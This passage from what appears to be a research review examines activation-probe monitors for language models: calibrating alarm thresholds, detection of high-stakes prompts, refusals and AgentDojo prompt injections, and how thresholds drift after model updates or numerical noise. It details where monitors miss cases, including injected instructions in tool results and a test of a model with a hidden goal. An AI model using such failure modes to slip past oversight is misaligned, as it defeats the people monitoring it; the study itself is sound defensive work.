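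The operator can avoid this problem by deciding what one review covers and calibrating on that unit. If a reviewer checks whole tasks, the operator takes the highest score from each normal task and applies the ranked-score rule to those scores. Ten readings from each of 59 tasks then count as 59 cases, not 590.

Schirmer and colleagues do this for a model's answers. Their monitor checks every step of an answer, and a false alarm at any step counts as one false alarm for the whole answer. *ConfGuard* (2026) compares the two approaches in a monitor for language-model agents that help with machine maintenance. Thresholds calibrated on separate time windows missed their false-alarm target, while those calibrated on whole machine histories met it when the calibration machines resembled the ones in service.

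The operator has to fix the unit before the test, because a different unit can give a very different result from the same scores. Gao also requires the operator to state in advance what the monitor should predict, when it takes its reading, which text-only monitor it has to beat, and what alarms cost.

### High-stakes messages and refusals

The first setting uses the high-stakes task from McKenzie and colleagues. They used GPT-4o to generate training examples, first creating situations and then messages about them in different tones, styles and languages. They removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise from words such as "minor" or "trivial". They then tested their probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool-use requests and posts about mental health, and the mean AUROC was above 0.91.

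Some words still misled the probe. When a question mentioned leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, the probe classified it as high-stakes, then changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". It missed prompts that recommended "responsible money laundering". It also gave a lower score to a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people. The probe improved significantly when the researchers added as few as 32 labelled examples from the service where it would run.

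GPT-4o also labelled the test examples, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the ambiguous ones. Live traffic contains many ambiguous cases, so the probe would probably do worse on it.

Gao's test appears to use their medical transcriptions, with 302 high-stakes and 302 low-stakes cases. The second setting is a benchmark for predicting, before Llama-3.2-3B (a small Meta model) writes anything, whether it will refuse a request. A refusal alone is not a reason for human review, so this setting tests the method more than it tests a practical alarm.

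The table covers all four settings. "Text" is a monitor that reads only the visible text, "activations" is a probe, and "both" combines their scores. The false-alarm rates come from the test data, and Gao fixed the thresholds beforehand on separate calibration cases.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Detected, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detected, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
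| High-stakes | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
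| | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Web agent | Text | 0.850 | – | – | – | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

On high-stakes messages, the combined monitor stayed well within its false-alarm targets but caught only 64% and 74% of the cases. Part of the shortfall comes from the small calibration set, which had 69 normal cases. At the 5% target, the rule had to set the threshold at the highest calibration score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 1.4%. A larger set would allow a lower threshold and might bring detection above 80%.

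More calibration data would help less with refusals, where Gao already had 372 normal cases. A plain 5% cutoff without a certificate still caught only 75% of refusals, so the scores of refused and answered requests overlap too much to separate them well at that false-alarm rate. A plain 10% cutoff caught 81%, but its false-alarm rate on the test was 11.4%.

In the refusal benchmark's published split, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data. Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762. The combined monitor caught 71% at the 5% target and 77% at the 10% target, so the overlap had inflated the results only slightly.

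### Injected instructions: when the target does not hold

AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools. Gao ran it with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor took its reading just after the agent received a tool result containing an injected instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out.

The agent attempted each case ten times, with some randomness in its choices. Gao scored alarms by case, counting a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the alarm and a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases that reached the monitoring point, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

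A probe that averages the activations of all tokens had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, yet it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target and only 4 at the 10% target. These results are not fully comparable, because the AUROC covers attempts and the detection rate covers cases. Scoring a safe case by the highest of its several attempts makes it look more suspicious, and so harder to distinguish from an unsafe one. With only 38 unsafe cases, the true detection rate at the 5% target could be as high as about 9%, which would still be far too low for an alarm.

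Before the test, Gao had chosen a different probe as the main one, which reads only the last token. Its AUROC on cases was 0.80. At the 5% target, it caught 2 of 38. At the 10% target, it caught 20 but raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). The text monitor and the combined monitor each had a false alarm rate of 20%.

Gao had 100 normal calibration cases, enough to certify the threshold at 10%. If the test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Both sets used the same model and type of attack but different user tasks, which may have been enough to change the scores. The certificate applies only to traffic like the calibration set, so a change in users' tasks can invalidate it even if the model isn't updated.

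Results also varied widely between tasks. At the 5% target, every detection came from tasks involving the messaging app Slack, and so did both of the text monitor's false alarms. That monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall, so a team monitoring only Slack would have had false alarms at about five times the overall rate.

Gao later repeated the calculation with a different number of attempts per case. At the 5% target, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases (36%) with one attempt and 2 of 38 (5%) with ten. The single-attempt detection rate also depended on which of the ten attempts Gao used, ranging from 5% to 94% at the 10% target. These variations are too large for the test to reliably estimate how the monitors would perform in service.

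### A web agent with too few calibration cases

The last setting is ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent works in a web application for managing customer records. The monitor read activations before each browser action to predict whether the task would fail. The test produced 2,237 readings from 173 valid runs. Many runs were variations on the same instruction, so Gao counted each instruction template as one case, which left 23 independent normal cases for calibration.

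The rule needs at least 59 cases to certify the 5% target and 29 to certify the 10% target. With 23 cases, the lowest false-alarm rate it can certify is 12.2%. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting its false-alarm rate of zero as a success would have hidden the fact that the monitor was effectively switched off.

All four tests use false-alarm targets of 5% or 10%, at least 100 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags. The models Gao names are small (3 to 7 billion parameters), and both agent tests use a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test covers only one kind of attack and had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had required in advance. The web test had 28 normal test templates instead of the required 29.

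The four settings were not a random sample of tasks, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao also didn't measure how long people would need to review the alarms or how much harm blocking a legitimate action would do. Without those measurements, nobody can say whether, for example, catching 20 of 38 injections is worth 14 false alarms.

### What activations can add to the text

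In principle, activations contain no information that the visible text lacks. Let $O$ be everything the model has read and $A = f(O)$ its activations, where $f$ is a fixed model. Anyone with $O$ and a copy of the model can calculate $A$. Any alarm rule $h(A)$ is therefore also a rule on the text, $h(f(O))$. In the language of information theory, the activations add nothing about an outcome $Y$ once $O$ is known:

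$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proved a similar result for BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences have the same representation. The researchers concluded that the useful question is how easily a classifier can extract that information.

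*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines usable information by limiting which predictors an observer may use. For someone with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message contains the same information as its decrypted version, but everyone else can use only the decrypted version. Computation can therefore create usable information, even though it can't create information in the strict sense.

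For a simpler example, suppose a payment request and its invoice each list an amount of either 100 or 200, and the request needs review if the amounts differ. A monitor that adds a fixed weight for each amount can't put both mismatched pairs above a threshold and both matched pairs below it, because the scores for the two mismatched pairs always have the same total as the scores for the two matched pairs. If the model has already compared the amounts and stored the result in its activations, a linear probe can read that result directly. A larger text monitor could also compare the amounts, but it would have to repeat work that the monitored model has already done.

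The argument assumes that the text monitor receives the model's full input and that the model is fixed. If a hidden instruction or an earlier part of the conversation is missing from the monitor's input, activations can provide information the monitor lacks. They can also do this when the difference is between two models, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, where two models had similar transcripts but only one had a hidden goal.

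Gao found gains in two of the four settings. On high-stakes messages, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% target by 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 43. At the 10% target, the gain was 8 points, and the interval included zero. The text monitor used only simple word features, so a stronger one might have achieved much of the gain without activations.

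The refusal test had a better text monitor, which included three predictions by a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Activations still added 11 points at the 5% target and 4 points at the 10% target, and both intervals excluded zero. The probe uses activations from a model with only 3 billion parameters, so it probably takes much less computation than the Qwen predictions, though Gao did not compare the total computation. In the two agent tests, activations gave no clear improvement. On AgentDojo, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught the same cases at the 10% target.

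In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, averaging the probe's score with that of a small fine-tuned text model worked better than either alone, even when the text model was the weaker of the two.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) tests whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. It compares monitors that have them with monitors trained on other runs of the same model with similar visible features. The monitors without the original activations recovered most of the performance, but having them gave a modest, consistent gain. The gain could be larger when rephrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. In such cases, the meaning of the text is a weaker guide to what the model will do, so a record of its computations is more useful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly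 reports that in earlier research, access to a model's internals helped less than hoped when the transcript already settled the answer.

Internal signals that take little computation can also miss many more errors than a separate model would. Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral 7B as it solved mathematics problems, using either the lowest probability it gave to any token in a step or the scores of another model trained to check mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm target of 30%, the checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. Token probabilities took almost no extra computation but caught only about half.

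Activation monitors can have almost no advantage over good text classifiers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares several monitors of harmful prompts. On prompts like the training data, all of them were nearly perfect. On reworded prompts, a linear probe had an AUROC 0.06 higher than a simple word-based classifier, but did no better than classifiers that used a general-purpose text embedding. The probe's one clear advantage was on prompts with a different framing, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of an embedding classifier. To achieve this, the probe needed 2,000 labelled examples of each class, which an operator looking for unfamiliar problems would not have.

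## Whether a threshold survives model updates and numerical noise

In the AgentDojo test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the false-alarm rate exceeded its target after the users' tasks changed. This can also happen when the tasks stay the same, because an activation monitor's scores depend on the model as well as the prompt, and operators compress, fine-tune and replace their models. Even an unchanged model can produce slightly different activations for the same prompt between runs.

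If an update changes a prompt's activation from $x$ to $x'$, the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ changes by $w\cdot(x'-x)$. Only the part of the change that lies along $w$ affects the score, however large the rest is. Even a small change along $w$ can move the scores of all prompts in the same direction while the threshold stays fixed.

### A shift of half a standard deviation

Suppose the scores of normal prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If a model update then raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean and flags 3.4% of normal prompts. On a million normal prompts a day, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 34,000.

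AUROC doesn't reveal this problem. If harmful prompts start with a mean score of 3 and the same spread, and their scores also rise by 0.5, the AUROC stays at 0.98 and the detection rate rises from 75% to 88%. A fall of 0.5 in all scores is more dangerous because detection drops to 57%. The false alarm rate also drops, to 0.24%, so an operator who looks only at the number of alarms might mistake the change for an improvement.

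A shift raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The same shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a rate of 5% by 2.5 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8. If the standard deviation also grows by a quarter, the rate in the example rises from 1% to 7.2%.

### How well the ranking survives

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, published in June 2026, Evan Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models and left the probes unchanged.

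Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 per weight instead of 16. The other seven fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Duan trained adapters for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model. The remaining update trained a safety adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

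| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Separate adapter | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged adapter | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter on a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training run. Adapters did almost the same damage whether they were kept separate or merged, so the cause is the change in weights, not how the server applies it. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a drop of 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

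The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The second figure is rough because each probe had at most about 150 normal test prompts, and 1% of those is one or two. It also holds the false-alarm rate at 1% for both versions of the model, so it doesn't measure what the rate would be if an operator kept the old threshold.

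*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much smaller losses. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models built from the same bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC fell by at most 0.015 on two test sets. Layer choice may explain part of the difference. Tsatsos selected layers where the signal was strong, while Duan's figures combine six layers, some of which are probably poor places for a probe.

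### How far the false-alarm rate moves

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts on an old model, set the threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate, and applied both unchanged to the new model. Across 18 comparisons, covering 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between these limits in seven. The table gives six examples.

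| Update | New false-alarm rate ÷ old | Detection, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 7B chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
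| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or about 15-fold. (The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from many splits of the data.) In the bell-curve example, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would produce the same rise. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and all 18 probes would still count as healthy by Duan's criteria.

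Most of the large increases came from replacing a base model with its chat version, which an operator of a live chat service is unlikely to do. In six of the eight comparisons where both models already had chat training, the rate stayed within a factor of two. But one of the eight, the Mistral update in the last row of the table, halved the detection rate and cut false alarms to about a twentieth.

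The purpose of a fine-tune seems to matter more than its length. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps. At the worst-affected layer, the probe's false-alarm rate was 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times its target after training on safety examples. Longer training did less damage. They suggest that safety training moves the activations of ordinary prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. They ran each fine-tune only once, so the multiples could differ in another run.

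### Finding the damage without new labels

Before testing the updated model, Duan predicted each probe's loss of AUROC from the type of update, the layer, and the original probe's quality and geometry. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simply using the average loss in similar past cases. On a model that the predictor had not seen, its correlation was 0.67, only slightly above the 0.64 from using past averages. Such predictions can help reviewers decide which probes to check first, but they estimate the change in how well a probe ranks inputs, not the change in its false-alarm rate.

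Once the updated model is available, the operator can instead test whether the threshold still works. Shire and Kim ran the stored normal calibration prompts through the updated model and used the mean and standard deviation of the new scores to estimate how many normal prompts would now score above the threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had changed by at least a factor of two, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Directly counting the prompts above the threshold worked about as well. Flagging large drops in AUROC caught 2% of the cases with such a change.

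The mean and standard deviation also gave the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. The mean alone was this accurate in 46 cases, so a simple shift like the one in the example often describes the change well, but not always.

### Repairing the probe

Duan retrained the probes on the new model's activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. Retraining needs labelled examples, so Duan also tested realignment, which runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that converts the new activations into the old ones. For a linear probe, the operator can multiply this matrix into the probe's weights once, so realignment adds no computation per prompt.

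Of the 216 cases tested, 111 were damaged, and realignment repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, but the results exceeded it. The harmfulness probes had an AUROC of about 0.955 after realignment, compared with 0.951 before the update.

A realigned probe still needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the realignment matrix and kept the old threshold. The false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 of 27 with the other.

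Another approach uses measurements that an update is less likely to change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed example prompts. Rotating the whole activation space doesn't change these angles. Probes trained on the angles kept more of their AUROC after updates than ordinary probes did.

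A pure rotation would also leave intrinsic dimension unchanged, because it preserves all distances between tokens. Real updates do more than rotate the activations, and none of these studies tested intrinsic dimension after an update. The problem is more obvious for the Mahalanobis distance, whose reference mean and covariance describe the old model's activations. The operator has to recompute both after every update.

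### Numerical noise

Even without an update, the same prompt can produce different activations. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on how many prompts they process together. A prompt's score can therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is.

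Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes for spam messages and the sentiment of film reviews. He used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats (one 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16). Bf16 is less precise than fp16 but covers a wider range. The table shows how often the same probe classified the same example differently in two runs.

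| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same answer text in both runs | Different answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th token of the answer | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th token of the answer | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th token of the answer | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Numerical noise rarely changes a verdict on the prompt. It matters more while the model is writing its answer, because a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text then continues differently. In bf16, changing only the batch size gave a different 20th token in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

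At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so the noise barely affected the total number of alarms. This fits the bell-curve example, where independent noise a tenth as large as the spread of the scores would raise a 1% false-alarm rate only to about 1.03%, because the noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

Khatri concludes that the affected examples lie very close to the threshold, though he doesn't report flip rates by distance from it. His probes used the ordinary boundary between two classes. He expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because they handle harder cases and use stricter thresholds.

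The type of probe made little difference to how much accuracy changed. For probes applied to the answer, accuracy changed by an average of 0.33 percentage points with linear probes, 0.24 with small neural networks with one hidden layer, and 0.28 with those with three. For probes applied to the prompt, the average change was 0.04 points. Scores based on nearest neighbours may be less stable, because changing the batch size in bf16 slightly changed which texts were closest to each other. The effective dimension of a collection of texts stayed within about 3% in most comparisons. This suggests that intrinsic dimension may also be stable, but the comparisons didn't test it on the tokens of a single prompt.

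Khatri's design can't isolate the effect of hardware, because he changed the number format along with the processor. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of Nvidia processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, yet the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

Gemma-3-4B, one of Khatri's models, produced values too large for the fp16 number format, and most of its activations became "not a number" (NaN), a code for an invalid result. In most programming languages, comparing NaN with a threshold returns false, so a simple monitor would never raise an alarm for invalid scores. It needs a separate check for them.

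### A recalibration routine

After an update, the operator can run known normal prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,000 prompts, which is enough to certify a 1% false-alarm target if the prompts are independent. The false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average, with both stored and fresh prompts. Detection did not always recover fully. For the Mistral update that raised false alarms the most, the detection rate was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% on the old model.

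The fresh prompts came from the same datasets as the stored ones. If users have changed too, the operator needs recent traffic to reset the threshold, and that traffic may contain attacks. Adding the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 raised the new threshold above every normal prompt's score and cut detection to less than 2%, so the manual check of the highest scores is essential when using recent traffic.

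Setting the threshold to flag the same share of unlabelled traffic as before is also risky. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, this method cut detection to between 21% and 32%, because the additional harmful prompts raised the threshold.

If several systems use the same score, the operator can rescale it instead of changing every threshold. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) does this for security detectors, so that a given score corresponds to the same false-alarm rate in every release. In one test, for target rates from 0.1% to 10%, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the target.

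Each threshold should have a version tag that records the model weights, adapter, quantisation, number format and layer it applies to. The tag should also record the text that the service adds around the user's prompt, which changed in three of Shire and Kim's updates. If the tag doesn't match the running model, the system should not use the threshold. None of these studies tested version tags, but the need for them follows from the results.

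An operator can check a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal prompts by running it on 1,000 fresh ones. If the true rate is still 1%, about 10 will score above the threshold. The chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%, as is the chance of 2 or fewer, so either result would be a good reason to stop using the threshold until someone has reset it. The operator also needs to test some labelled harmful prompts, because a reset can restore the false-alarm rate even if the probe no longer detects much. This procedure is inferred from the evidence, and the studies did not test it.

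Switching off the alarm leaves the traffic unmonitored, so where possible the operator should recalibrate the threshold before releasing the new model and keep the old model in service until the new threshold passes both checks.

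## Combining signals and sending cases to human reviewers

Even a carefully set threshold produces mostly false alarms when few cases need review. In the earlier base-rate example, with 1,000 real cases among a million daily prompts, a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 50,750 prompts, of which 800 are real cases. Adding a second signal can raise the share of correct flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. Human reviewers then have to handle the remaining flags.

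### The likelihood-ratio rule

The likelihood ratio of a score is its probability among cases that need review divided by its probability among all other cases. Let $R$ stand for the cases that need review, $N$ for the others, and $\pi$ for the share that need review. For a case with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the odds that it needs review are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p(s_1\mid R)}{p(s_1\mid N)}\times\frac{p(s_2\mid s_1,R)}{p(s_2\mid s_1,N)}$$

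The rule flags every case whose odds exceed a threshold. If the probabilities are correct, no other way of combining the two scores catches more cases at the same false-alarm rate. The last factor in the odds measures how much the second score adds once the first is known. If the two scores are independent within each group, this factor is the second score's own likelihood ratio.

A flag from the example monitor has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 5%, which is 16. It raises the odds from 1:999 to 16:999, a probability of 1.6%. Suppose a second monitor has the same two rates and makes its errors independently. When both flag a prompt, the odds are 256:999, a probability of 20%. If the second monitor flags exactly the same prompts as the first, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no information.

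| Rule | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 640 | 2,498 | 20% |
| Both flag, errors partly coincide | 720 | 24,975 | 2.8% |
| Both flag, errors always coincide | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 960 | 97,403 | 1.0% |

The third row assumes that, among prompts flagged by the first monitor, the second flags 90% of the real cases and 50% of the harmless ones. The second monitor's likelihood ratio is then only 1.8.

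Requiring both flags also misses some cases that need review, so it is fairer to compare scores at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose each score averages 1.5 points higher on cases that need review than on other cases, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one score catches 20% of the cases that need review. Adding a second, equally good score raises this to 42% if the two are independent within each group, 28% if their correlation within each group is 0.5, and 22% if it is 0.9.

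The scores of two good detectors will correlate across all traffic because both are higher on real cases, and this correlation does no harm. How much the second detector adds depends on how strongly the scores correlate within the real cases and within the other inputs.

Combining activations with text classifiers is well tested, and in several of the earlier studies the combined monitor outperformed either one alone. By contrast, averaging EleutherAI's activation detectors achieved little because they failed on the same tasks.

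A geometric score that ranks cases backwards can still be used in the rule, because a large distance then has a likelihood ratio below 1. The operator needs labelled cases to detect the reversal.

User history changes the prior odds that a prompt needs review. If 1 in 20 prompts from accounts with confirmed misuse needs review, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability to 46%. The history should include only confirmed cases. If it also counts unreviewed flags, a customer who writes to an English-language help desk in Faroese will build up a record of false alarms, and the rule would wrongly treat each one as new evidence even though the language caused them all.

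### Distance and perplexity in summaries

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether distance could help decide when to withhold a model's output. They used a summariser trained on BBC articles and also tested it on articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues.

The method averages the last-layer activations over the tokens, separately for the input and the summary. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the BBC examples minus the squared distance from a broad collection of web text. For example, a text with squared distances of 900 and 700 scores 200, while one with 900 and 1,100 scores −200 because it is closer to the BBC examples than to the web text. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, subtracting the web-text distance raised the input score's AUROC from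 0.65 to 0.83.

The perplexity of the summary was poor at detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, ranking them as slightly more normal than the BBC's (AUROC 0.42). It was also less informative about summary quality when the input was unusual. The table shows how well each score agreed with people's ratings of the summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

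| Score | BBC articles only | Four sources mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Regression on perplexity and both distances | 0.235 | 0.422 |
| Separate model that checks the summary against the article | 0.337 | 0.381 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.300 means that the score orders 65% of pairs correctly, and 0.422 means 71%. Summing percentile ranks works nearly as well as the regression and requires no quality ratings to set the weights.

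Distance barely predicts which BBC summaries are good. It therefore probably helps on the mixed set by distinguishing between sources, since the model summarised some sources much better than others. An operator whose traffic all comes from one kind of source is likely to benefit little.

Distance also helped in translation, but on its own it beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of the translations. Perplexity was the better single score for a service that withholds few translations. The combined score did best at almost every withholding rate.

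In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) note that whole-text distances had done worse than simple baselines at choosing which large language model outputs to withhold. They instead measure the distance of every generated token, at every layer, from a reference set of tokens from good answers. A regression trained on graded answers then combines the layers, with the probability of the whole answer as an optional extra input. This method needs more labels than earlier work, but they report substantial improvements over earlier methods on eleven datasets.

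*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, including some based on Mahalanobis distance, using four tests of hallucination and three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was strong in some settings but often weak, and the best score depended on the task and the model. Some of the better scores ranked responses similarly, which suggests that combining them would add little, though the study did not test combinations.

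### Disagreement between samples

Another signal comes from asking the model the same question several times. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

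They combined this with a probe that reads the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Disagreement | Probe | Both | Rank correlation of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
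| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

Combining the two signals worked better than using the better one alone for Qwen and Gemma, but not for Llama or Ministral. Across this dataset and two sets of medical questions, the combination was better in 5 of the 12 pairs of model and dataset. The worst result was for Ministral on medical exam questions, where disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.772 and the combination had 0.628. Each dataset had only about 150 test questions, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

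Combining the two signals sometimes hurt, possibly because the regression that weights them was trained on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the regression probably gave the probe too much weight. An operator can avoid this by fitting the weights on separate questions.

Adding the probe to the disagreement measure should help most when the model is confidently wrong. Qwen often gave ten answers with the same meaning, which were right for some questions and wrong for others. Disagreement is zero in all these cases, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but the probe gave many of the wrong answers higher risk scores. Measuring disagreement also takes much more computation, because the model has to generate ten answers to each question.

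*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) shows the risk of combining signals with fixed weights. Its system averages three measures between 0 and 1: agreement among three samples, stability across rephrasings of the question, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied documents. The system withholds the answer if the average is below 0.45.

Suppose the first two measures are 0.67 and 0.60. If half of the answer's words appear in the user's documents, the third measure is 0.5, the score is 0.41 and the user gets the answer. If the user supplied no documents, the third measure is 0, the score rises to 0.58 and the system withholds the answer. The system therefore treats missing documents as evidence against the answer. The likelihood-ratio rule instead gives a missing signal a factor of 1 unless its absence is informative.

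### Output confidence against activation probes

Output confidence, the probability the model gave to its own answer, takes almost no extra computation. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared it with linear probes on 500 TriviaQA questions. The table's middle columns show the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, using the best of five positions for the probe. The last column covers only the position before the answer starts.

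| Model | Best probe | Output confidence | Probe before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia (160 million) | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia (410 million) | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
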